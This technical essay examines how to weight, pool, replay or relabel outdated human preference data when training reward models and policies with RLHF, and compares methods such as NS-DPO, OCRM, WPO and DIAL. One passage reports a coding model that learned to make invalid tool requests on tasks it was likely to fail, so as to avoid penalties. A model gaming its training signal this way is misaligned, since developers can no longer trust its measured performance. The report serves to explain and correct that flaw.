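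The same test included a sliding-window version, SW-DPO, which drops every comparison older than a set age. A window of 33 steps, the exact time since preferences had settled, matched NS-DPO's final accuracy but needed more training steps. A window of 10 steps took longer still, while windows longer than 33 steps included conflicting labels and lowered accuracy. Discounting was therefore the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know when preferences changed. The researchers did not try SW-DPO on a language model.

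They did try NS-DPO on one, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using three kinds of artificial drift.

| Data | What changed | NS-DPO compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on world issues | Opinions moved gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% accuracy, against about 55% |
| General chatbot answers | One reward model's preferences suddenly replaced another's | Up to about 20 points better |
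| Answers to risky requests, sudden change | Safety replaced helpfulness | Up to about 20 points better |
| Answers to risky requests, gradual change | Safety gradually replaced helpfulness | More than 10 points better |

The largest gaps between NS-DPO and ordinary DPO appeared when most preferences had reversed and the change had come late. Suppose every preference reverses at step 81 of 100. Ordinary DPO then learns the old preferences because 80% of its labels are outdated. With γ at 0.95, NS-DPO gives the latest 20 steps 65% of the total weight, so it learns the current preferences. In the chatbot tests, NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% even when every preference reversed.

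For the sudden switch from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch. A developer would know the date of a new guideline, but not of a slow change in what raters expect. The researchers also added the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend, but this barely helped.

Without any drift, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on the chatbot data. That test used 10,000 comparisons, which were still equivalent to nearly 4,000 after discounting. In the four-batch calculation, which had far fewer labels, discounting increased the variance by half when there was no drift. Son and colleagues therefore generalize too far in concluding that discounting does no harm when a developer is unsure whether preferences have changed.

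### Age is a rough guide to drift

In all these drifts, the standard depended on the date the researchers gave each comparison, and the answers came from fixed datasets. The policy's progress therefore could not affect the standard, and the answers did not change along with the labels. The results show that discounting can handle outdated labels, but not that it works when standards rise as the policy improves.

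If raters adapt to the policy, a label's age may be a poor guide to how outdated it is. A developer could reduce each label's weight according to the change measured on an anchor set since that label was collected, instead of by a fixed fraction per round.

There is some evidence that people's judgments drift over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on people's answers to moral questions and tested them on the same people's later answers. For one group of participants, the models' errors increased over time in all four settings, though the increase in one setting fell just short of statistical significance.

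A single γ also discounts everyone's labels equally, even those of people whose preferences are stable. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy avoid this by tracking errors separately for each user. In their simulation of gradual drift, the system ended 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating. They did not compare it with discounting by age. In RLHF, a developer could similarly use a different γ for each kind of label, discounting complaints about invented sources little or not at all and judgments of tone more.

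### Deriving the policy weight

If only the answers have changed, a label's relevance depends on whether the current policy would give the labelled answers, not on the label's age. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, therefore weights each old comparison by how much more or less often it would occur under the current policy than under the earlier one.

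For two answers y1 and y2 to the same prompt, the weight is the probability of the whole record now, divided by its probability when the developer collected it:

w = [P(prompt) × π_new(y1) × π_new(y2) × P(label)] / [P(prompt) × π_old(y1) × π_old(y2) × P(label)].

The prompt and label probabilities appear on both lines and cancel, which leaves

w = [π_new(y1) × π_new(y2)] / [π_old(y1) × π_old(y2)].

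With these weights, the average loss on the old comparisons has the same expected value as the average loss on comparisons of the new policy's answers. The developer can compute the weights from just the probability of each old answer under both policies, without collecting new labels.

The label probability cancels only if people would still judge the answers as they did before. Suppose raters used to prefer y1 80% of the time and now prefer it 40% of the time. The correct weight would then include an extra factor of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for a label in favour of y1 and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for a label in favour of y2. A developer who could calculate these factors would already know the new preferences. Policy weights leave these factors out, so they assume no concept drift.

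### Why correct labels can still mislead

In the earlier example, people liked 200-word answers best, but the reward model was misspecified because it could only learn a straight line. Such a model can't fit every answer well, and its errors are smallest on the answers most common in its training data. Training on more labels of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the same imperfect fit.

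Suppose we have 1,000 old comparisons. In 900 of them, both answers are shorter than 200 words and the longer one wins. In the other 100, both are longer than 200 words and the shorter one wins. A reward model trained on these comparisons without weights learns that longer answers are better.

The current policy writes long answers, so 90% of its comparisons would be of the long kind. Each short comparison gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9, and each long one gets 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The 900 short comparisons then have a total weight of 100, and the 100 long ones have a total weight of 900. The reward model therefore learns that shorter is better, which is the correction the current policy needs.

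This correction makes the estimate noisier. The effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × (1/9)² + 100 × 9²), so the 1,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 123 unweighted ones. The correction also requires the old policy to have written some long answers, because otherwise there would be none to give more weight to.

### How the weights explode

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to each token compound. If the current policy makes each token about 5% more likely than the earlier policy did (a log ratio of 0.05), a 100-token answer has a weight of e^5, or about 148. A comparison of two such answers has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000.

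One comparison like this among 999 others, each with a weight of 1, would reduce the effective sample size to about 1.1. The reward model would learn almost entirely from a single label, which could be a rater's mistake.

Such large weights are a normal result of successful training. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy leads, in theory, to

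π_new(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, a common setting, a lead of only 0.5 in reward makes one answer's weight 22,000 times as large as another's.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the error from having a limited number of labels is at most proportional to the largest weight, W. Part of their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if W doubles, keeping that part the same takes four times as many labels. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) links a reward model's error on a new policy to the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the new data are from the training data. In a large sample with importance weights, 1 plus this divergence equals the number of labels divided by the effective sample size. The paper also separates the part due to new prompts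 from the part due to new answers, which matters because prompt probabilities don't cancel if users have started to ask different questions.

### Flattening the weights

One way to control the weights is flattening, which raises each one to a power η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the weights stay as they are, and at η = 0 they all become 1. Lowering η reduces noise but corrects less of the shift.

| η | Weight of a comparison now 22,000 times as likely | Weight of one now 22,000 times less likely |
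|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001 for all their main language-model experiments. They also replaced the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening. With these two settings, no comparison could have a weight above about 1.002. Weights can fall further below 1 for answers that the current policy would almost never give, but most comparisons probably counted nearly equally.

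### Off-policy correction in practice

The complete method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), works in stages:

1. The developer trains a reward model on comparisons of the initial policy's answers, and optimises the policy against it.
2. The developer calculates a weight for every stored comparison from the probabilities of its answers under the initial and current policies.
3. The same comparisons, now weighted, train a new reward model.
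4. Policy training continues with the new reward model. The penalty now discourages moving away from the latest policy instead of the initial one.

Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated. In the researchers' tests, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary training on the same number of samples.

The OCRM experiments covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. A large reward model both labelled the training data and scored the results. The table shows how often it scored the trained policy's answers above reference answers. "Ordinary RLHF" means reinforcement learning against a single, unweighted reward model.

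| Task and model | DPO | Ordinary RLHF | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

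OCRM with three stages did best in every row except one, where two stages did slightly better. The gains over ordinary RLHF were large for summaries but only about 3 points for the chatbot. Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano instead gave the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with ordinary RLHF to 70.4% with OCRM.

#### How much did the weights contribute?

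Another test suggests that most of the gain came from the new penalty in step 4. In single runs on summaries, ordinary RLHF scored 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method, OCRM, scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The 1.1-point gap between the new penalty alone and two-stage OCRM is smaller than the typical variation between runs. The test also didn't include a version that retrained the reward model without weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from retraining alone.

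Results for other values of η were inconclusive. With two stages, the win rate was 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary RLHF. If the size of the weights were important, these results should show a clearer pattern.

The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers did not flatten them. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it could not fit the whole reward function. Ordinary training improved the policy at first and then made it worse, while OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three stages. Policy weights can evidently work when behaviour is simple enough to keep the weights moderate. It remains unclear whether weights for long answers can be large enough to make a difference and still be safe.

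OCRM also assumes that all comparisons come from one known policy. In iterated RLHF, each batch has its own π_old, so the developer has to save the probability of every answer when the policy writes it. The researchers leave feedback from several policies to future work.

### When the old policy is unknown

Developers often use comparisons between answers from other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot obtain. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use only the current policy's probabilities. They imagine sampling pairs of answers from the current policy and keeping only those that already have a label. Each pair would turn up in proportion to π_new(y1) × π_new(y2), so weighted preference optimisation (WPO) multiplies the pair's DPO loss by that product.

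WPO uses an answer's average log probability per token so that long answers don't get tiny weights. It also adjusts for how concentrated the policy's next-token probabilities are at each point in the text, so that the policy's own typical answers get weights near 1.

Ackermann and colleagues object that these weights are correct only if the old policy gave all answers with equal probability. Suppose the old and current policies both give brief answers 80% of the time and detailed ones 20% of the time. Every weight should then be 1, because the mix of answers hasn't shifted. Weighting brief answers by 0.8 and detailed ones by 0.2 would raise the share of brief answers in training to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The stored data already contain more brief answers, so this weighting counts their frequency twice. The researchers accept that WPO may be reasonable when the old probabilities are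 unknown.

WPO improved on DPO in its original tests, which averaged five runs. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for a Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3. In the OCRM experiments, however, WPO beat DPO in three of the six combinations of task and model and lost in the other three.

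Zhou and colleagues also found that weighting examples by only the rejected answer's probability worked about as well as using both answers' probabilities. Using only the preferred answer's probability did worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. A likely reason is that DPO pushes down the probability of rejected answers, which achieves little if the policy would never give those answers anyway. Good answers from another model can still teach the policy something new. A developer short of rating time could therefore keep old examples of good answers for longer and collect new examples of the current policy's mistakes.

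### Learning the weights during training

A developer can also train a model to choose the weights. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, do this with a small network that looks at how strongly the policy already agrees with a stored comparison. The network outputs a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the policy writes eight new answers to the same prompt, and a reward model picks a preferred and a rejected one. The loss then mixes the old and new pairs:

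loss = w × (loss on the old pair) + (1 − w) × (loss on the new pair).

Every eight training steps, the network updates its weights. It raises w for comparisons like those where the policy agrees more with the old pair than with the new one, and lowers w in the opposite case.

With Llama 3.1, the method won 47.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 43.8% for a version of DPO that uses only new answers and 18.2% for DPO on the stored data. Fixing w at 0.5 reduced the win rate to 39.3%, which is good evidence that the learned weights helped. With Qwen 2.5, the method led the version using only new answers by less than one point. It still needed new annotations, though 42% fewer than labelling answers to every prompt.

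These weights cannot distinguish an outdated label from one the policy has yet to learn, since both conflict with the policy's current preferences. If the policy has already learned an outdated preference, the old label matches it and gets a high weight. The reward model that labeled the new answers was also trained on the same dataset as the policy, so its labels still followed the old standard. Using this method against concept drift would require current human judgments of the new pairs.

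### Adapting the reward model to unlabelled answers

New answers can be useful before anyone labels them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use them to change how the reward model represents text. Their method, DIAL, gives the reward model an additional part called a critic and trains three things together:

- The critic learns to tell the internal representations of old answers from those of new ones.
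- The language model underneath changes its representations to make this harder.
- The part that predicts rewards keeps learning from the old labels.

If this works, old and new answers of similar quality end up with similar representations, so what the reward model learned about the old answers also applies to the new ones.

Wu and Choudhury tried this during reinforcement learning on 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, such as a harmless question about how to "kill" a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, the policy wrote one new answer to each, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these answers. Over three runs, the policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The correct response to each prompt never changed, so the test involved only covariate shift.

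Their theorem relies on the same condition. For a reward model whose output changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs,

error on new answers ≤ error on old answers + (K / 2) × distance between old and new answers.

Both errors are defined relative to a single true reward function. If raters have changed their minds, a reward model can fit the old labels perfectly, make old and new answers indistinguishable, and still score the new answers incorrectly.

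DIAL can also match the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury give the example of an odd-one-out task where the old data contain a vegetable among fruits and the new data contain a fruit among vegetables. The reward model could learn to represent fruits and vegetables alike and keep the rule "not a fruit", which would be wrong on the new data. In RLHF, the new answers are usually better than the old ones, so making the two groups look alike could hide the improvement that the model should reward.

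*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model so that it can follow changes in the policy during training. It reports better results with little extra computation. But those states contain no information about changes in the raters, so this method also corrects only for covariate shift.

### Can age and policy weights be combined?

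When answers and standards both change, the correct weight for an old label is a product:

correct weight = (change in the probability of the answers) × (change in the probability of the label).

An importance weight supplies the change in the answers. The age weight γ^age is only a rough substitute for the change in the label, because it is the same for labels that raters still agree with and labels that they would now reverse. Multiplying the two is still a natural approach:

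combined weight = γ^age × w^η.

Neither Son and colleagues nor Ackermann and colleagues tested this combination, and it has two likely problems. One is that estimates become noisier because the effective sample size shrinks. Suppose a developer has 2,000 comparisons in four equal batches and gives each batch half the weight of the next newer one. The effective sample size is then about 1,320. If policy weights alone would reduce the effective sample size to 30% of the total, and they vary independently of age, using both sets of weights reduces it to about 400.

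The two weights can also cancel each other. With γ at 0.95, a label 27 steps old has an age weight of 0.25. If the current policy is four times as likely to produce that pair of answers, the policy weight without flattening is 4, and the combined weight is 1. The label then counts as much as a new one, even if it is outdated. This is most likely for answers that training has encouraged, including any it encouraged because of an old standard.

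A developer could choose γ and η by setting aside some of the newest comparisons, training a reward model with each combination of values, and keeping the combination whose model best predicts the comparisons set aside. If no combination does better than γ = 1 and η = 0, there is no reason to use weights. With 500 comparisons set aside and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the test could rule out bad settings but would rarely distinguish between two good ones.

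## When does it pay to keep or relabel everything?

The simplest way to handle old feedback is to pool it, training on every stored comparison at full weight. Pooling is worthwhile while raters' standards stay the same, because the old labels cost nothing extra and cover behaviour that the current policy no longer shows. If standards have changed, pooling keeps labels that are now wrong. People can correct those labels by judging the old answers again, which costs least when the developer knows which answers the change affects.

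### Four rounds with an unchanging judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested pooling directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model chose the better answer in place of a human rater. The researchers then fitted a smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, to these choices and optimised the policy against it.

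They compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

| Rule | Comparisons used in round 4 | Of these, from the latest batch |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed-size sample from all batches | 1,000 | About 250 |
| Pool all batches | 4,000 | 1,000 |

A policy can earn a higher score simply by moving further from its starting point, so the researchers compared scores at equal distances. Their measure of distance was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

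KL = average of log(π_new(answer) / π_start(answer)) over the new policy's own answers.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a 256-token answer, the longest the experiment allowed, 50 nats means the new policy typically makes each token about 1.2 times as probable as the starting policy did. At 200 nats, the factor is about 2.2.

Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and it was already ahead in the second round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy collapsed to negative scores, while the fourth-round policies stayed positive under all three rules. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

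Pooling needed more training but no extra labels. Over four rounds, the pooled reward models trained on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total, while the other rules used 4,000. The researchers also tried combining the reward models from all the rounds instead of pooling the data, which took less training. With small reward models, this did no better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round.

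### Did old data help, or just more data?

Most of pooling's advantage came from having more labels. Pooling clearly beat the fixed-size sample, which had the same mix of label ages but a quarter as many labels.

The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest batch, although about three quarters of its labels were about earlier policies. Replacing new labels with old ones therefore did no visible harm. It may have helped, but the gap was small, and the latest-batch rule had only four runs while the others had eight.

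No run used 4,000 comparisons that all came from the latest policy, so the experiment cannot show whether an old label is as useful as a new one. Anthropic's equal-sized datasets from 2022 provide some evidence, since a mixture of old and new comparisons beat old comparisons alone. But Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved, so better labels may explain some of that gain.

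The design may also have favoured old data. The policy was reset to its starting point each round, so it passed again through the kind of behaviour that the early labels describe. Old labels might be less useful to a policy that continues from where it stopped. The researchers tried this, but the policies could not recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

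The gold model's standard never changed, so the experiment supports pooling under covariate shift but provides no evidence about concept drift. Repeating it with labellers whose standards change, as in the three-labeller test, would provide that evidence.

When all batches are pooled, the reward model takes longer to learn a change in raters' preferences the later in the project the change comes. Suppose raters reverse some preference, and every batch contains the same number of comparisons that involve it. If they reverse it after round 1, three of the four batches reflect the new preference by round 4, and the pooled reward model learns it. If they reverse it after round 3, only one of the four does. After a reversal at the end of round 10, it would take more than ten further rounds for the new labels to outnumber the old.

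### What developers do with old batches

In 2022, Anthropic's team added each new batch of comparisons to the existing ones and then trained a new preference model and a new policy from scratch, about once a week for five weeks. Only 22,000 of the roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons involved policies from this weekly loop. The team also gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, because RLHF tends to make a single policy's answers less varied.

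Meta has continued to pool feedback from different policies to train reward models, but the labelling task changed as the Llama 3 models improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how annotators judging the use of tools, such as a search engine, began with single exchanges, moved on to whole dialogues, and finally assessed tasks involving several steps and data analysis. Pooling this kind of feedback mixes different tasks as well as different policies.

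The *CharacterFlywheel* chatbot team, whose accuracy matrix showed little conflict between batches, also changed some of its questions to annotators as new features and faults appeared. It kept two questions the same throughout: whether a reply refused a reasonable request, and whether it repeated a stock pattern. Keeping questions like these constant lets a developer compare the answers across batches.

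That team was stricter about the answers it used to train the policy directly. With each model update, it rebuilt one of its main training sets from the latest user conversations. It generated several replies to each conversation and kept the best one if the reward model scored it highly enough. The team still used older data, including preference data from Llama 3.1, in a short DPO stage to patch urgent safety and style problems.

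The coding-tool company Cursor keeps much less. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it trains its coding model on users' reactions to the current version. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the model being trained. The researchers argue that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor reports that releasing a version of its Tab model and collecting the next data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

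Cursor can do this because each cycle brings in billions of tokens of interactions. A team that pays people for a few thousand comparisons a week would lose much more by doing the same. In an A/B test, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, but the test did not compare training on fresh feedback with training on a longer history.

Discarding data by type can also create a loophole, as it did in Composer's training. The developers originally dropped examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Because these requests carried no penalty, the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Discarding feedback that looks unusual might create the same loophole, though discarding it by age would not.

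### Replay when the new labels are weaker

Developers who use DPO can also mix old comparisons into each new round. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested how large the old share should be. Their method, DICE, lets a policy label its own answers. After a round of DPO, the policy defines a score for any answer:

score = τ × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) − penalty for length,

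where π_ref is the policy before that round. An answer scores highly if the latest training made it more probable. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the best and worst of them form a new comparison.

Each round used 9,600 comparisons, some from this process and the rest from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the policy's original training. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the better of two rounds.

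| Share of old comparisons | Zephyr, 7B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DICE | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| 0% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| 10% | Not tested | 27.6% |
| 25% | 17.9% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 20.7% | 23.6% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 13.4% | 22.5% |

Training only on old comparisons was the worst choice for both models, and in a second round it lowered Zephyr's score to 4.6%. The benefit of adding some old data is less clear. The best proportion of old data beat using none by 1.8 points for Zephyr and 0.6 for Llama 3. Zephyr did worse with 25% old data than with either 0% or 50%, which suggests that chance affected the results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, Llama 3 scored the same with 10% old data as with none.

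The researchers used old data to keep the policy from reinforcing its own mistakes. The policy's labels agreed with GPT-4o's on only about 70% of a sample of 500 pairs. The researchers suggest that Llama 3 needed less replay because its own answers were better. Replay did not prevent a decline in a third round, when Zephyr fell from 20.7% to 14.0% and Llama 3 from 27.6% to 20.6%.

In DICE, the old labels are more trustworthy than the new ones, which the policy generates itself. When human feedback is subject to concept drift, the new labels are more trustworthy because only they reflect what people want now. DICE therefore supports replay as protection against poor automatic labels, but the replay shares that worked best there don't show how much old human feedback to keep.

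### Rescoring with an updated reward model

PEBBLE, a robot-training method from 2021, relabels old behaviour with its reward model. It stores each step of the robot's behaviour with the reward model's reward for that step, and the policy learns from these records many times. When new human comparisons change the reward model, the stored rewards no longer match it, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them. This keeps old experience usable without any more human work.

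Relabeling stored rewards with the current reward model removes one kind of staleness, in which the rewards lag behind the model, but it cannot correct the human comparisons that trained the model. Suppose raters preferred detailed answers 60% of the time in 500 old comparisons and prefer them 40% of the time in 500 new ones. A reward model fitted to all 1,000 predicts 50%. If the developer uses it to relabel the old comparisons, their labels will shift from a 60% preference to a 50% preference, which matches neither set of ratings.

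A developer who wants to update old comparisons automatically should therefore use a reward model fitted only to recent labels. But that model may be unreliable on old answers, which look different from those it was trained on, and only new human labels can add information about what people now think.

### How much is an old batch still worth?

Before paying for new judgments, a developer needs to know how useful the old ones still are. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that can be used to calculate this. The formula concerns estimates about a simulated robot, but the same arithmetic applies to an average over human labels.

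Let n be the number of old labels, v the variance of one label, and M the amount by which the true value has moved since people gave them. An estimate from the old labels has a squared error of M² + v/n. A fresh batch of m labels has a squared error of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of fresh labels that would be as accurate as the old batch:

worth of the old batch = v / (M² + v/n).

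If the developer weights the old and new labels optimally, adding the old batch is equivalent to adding exactly this many fresh labels. One example is a batch of 2,000 old comparisons between detailed and brief answers, with v = 4 as in the four-batch calculation.

| Shift in log-odds | Shift in the win rate, near 50% | Worth in fresh labels | Rejudging all the pairs pays if each costs less than |
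|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 2,000 | Never pays |
| 0.05 | 1.2 points | 889 | 56% of a new pair |
| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 333 | 83% of a new pair |
| 0.3 | 7.4 points | 43 | 98% of a new pair |

The last column is calculated from the value that relabelling would add. At a shift of 0.1, relabelling the 2,000 old pairs raises the batch's worth from 333 new pairs to 2,000, a gain of 1,667. Buying 1,667 new pairs would add the same value, so relabelling is cheaper if rejudging an old pair costs less than 83% (1,667 / 2,000) of the price of a new one.

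Suppose a rater spends two minutes writing a prompt and three minutes reading and judging the answers. Rejudging an old pair then takes 60% as long as collecting a new one, which is worthwhile at a shift of 0.1 but not at 0.05. Rejudging is worthwhile less often if the old pairs no longer resemble the policy's answers. If each old pair is only 70% as useful as a new one, the limit at a shift of 0.1 falls from 83% to 58% of the time a new pair takes, and collecting new pairs becomes the better use of the rater's time.

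The calculation assumes that the new judgment replaces the old one. A developer could keep both, but a second label on the same pair may add little. In a *CharacterFlywheel* experiment, three annotators judged each pair at about the same stage of the project. A reward model trained on all three labels matched 70.6% of the annotators' unanimous choices, while one trained on a single random label per pair matched 71.0%. If standards have not changed, it is better to collect extra labels on different pairs.

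Under the formula, an archive of old labels, however large, is worth at most v/M² fresh labels, which is 400 at a shift of 0.1. This limit applies separately to each quantity the reward model has to learn, so an archive can be almost worthless on tone and still valuable on invented sources.

### Old answers or new answers to old prompts?

The three minutes a rater would take to rejudge an old pair are usually better used comparing two new answers that the current policy writes to the same prompt. Generating answers is cheap, so this costs about as much as rejudging the old pair, but the label reflects how the policy behaves now. Meta's chatbot team did much the same with stored conversations.

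Rejudging old answers is worthwhile mainly when they contain something that the new ones lack. For example, suppose a developer with 10,000 stored comparisons adds a guideline that raters should penalise emojis. A text search finds 1,000 pairs in which one answer uses far more emojis than the other.

- Rejudging those 1,000 pairs takes 50 hours, at three minutes each.
- If one in ten pairs of new answers differs in this way, finding 1,000 such pairs takes 10,000 comparisons, or 500 hours, even with old prompts.
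- Dropping the 1,000 pairs takes no time, but leaves the reward model with little evidence about emojis.

The reward model would also learn other things from the new comparisons, so the extra 450 hours would not all be wasted. But rejudging corrects the known fault first and keeps the other 9,000 labels. Rejudging works less well when people's expectations rise gradually, because no search can pick out the labels they would now change. The developer would have to sample old pairs at random to find where people now disagree with the original labels.

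Old answers can also be worth keeping when behaviour takes a lot of time or money to produce, as with a physical robot or a coding agent that works for hours. Rejudging a stored recording avoids running the task again.

Relabelling old pairs cannot supply labels on behaviour that no earlier policy showed. If only the latest policy has learned to write convincing but false explanations, the archive contains no examples of them for raters to reject.

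Labellers might return to the old standard if a session is full of old answers, as with anchor sets, so developers should mix the pairs for relabelling with new ones.

### Detecting a change is easier than responding to it

The replay study that supplied the formula also tested whether a program could decide when to discard old data. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk by building a model of how its body moves. During training, the researchers halved the strength of the actuators that drive its joints. In some runs the weakness was permanent, and in others it came and went. The table shows scores after the change, averaged over five runs.

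| Data the robot replays | Permanent weakness | Recurring weakness | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 177 | 481 | 936 |
| Latest 10,000 steps | 323 | 290 | 735 |
| Full history, with less weight on badly predicted steps | 163 | 464 | 936 |
| A deliberately varied selection of past data | 387 | 484 | 816 |

The window nearly doubled the score after a permanent change, but lowered it by about 200 points when nothing had changed. Reducing a step's weight based on its prediction error did not help, perhaps because a model can predict a step badly for reasons other than the step's age. The varied selection did not have the worst result in any column.

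In a separate set of runs with the permanent weakness, the researchers emptied the store once, when the change happened, and then let it grow. Emptying it once scored 425, compared with 288 for the continuous window and 220 for the full history. A developer who replaces a guideline on a known date could likewise drop the affected labels once and pool everything after that. With the recurring weakness, however, emptying the store scored 312, compared with 487 for the full history.

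To automate the choice, the researchers used the robot's movements to estimate how strongly its joints responded to commands. Their program looked for a change in this response. It recommended the window only if the response had fallen by at least 40% and age separated outdated data from valid data well enough.

The program detected the permanent change in all five runs, one walking attempt after it happened, but chose the better strategy in only three. In the other two, it misjudged which data were outdated. It estimated the fall at 36% in one of these, just under the limit, and at 43% in the other. Across 24 training histories with different kinds of change, it chose correctly in 19. It had the benefit of hindsight because it analysed each complete history, and the researchers had set its limits using results from the same robot.

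The scores do not carry over to human labels. Halving the actuators' strength is a large, sudden change to the robot's physics, while a change in raters' standards may be slow and leave most comparisons intact. The robot also generates thousands of measurements for free, whereas each human judgment costs money. Even among robots, the benefit varied. With a different learning algorithm, the window gained only 8 points after permanent damage to an actuator, which is within the margin of error.

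Choosing how to respond to an alarm is probably hard with people too, and may be harder. An alarm shows that something has changed, but the choice between keeping, relabelling and discarding depends on how much has changed and for which answers. In the earlier example with 400 anchor pairs, the share of reversed preferences could be anywhere from 4% to 41%. A developer should probably keep nearly all the old labels if the share is 4%, but most of the old batch's value would be gone if it is 41%.
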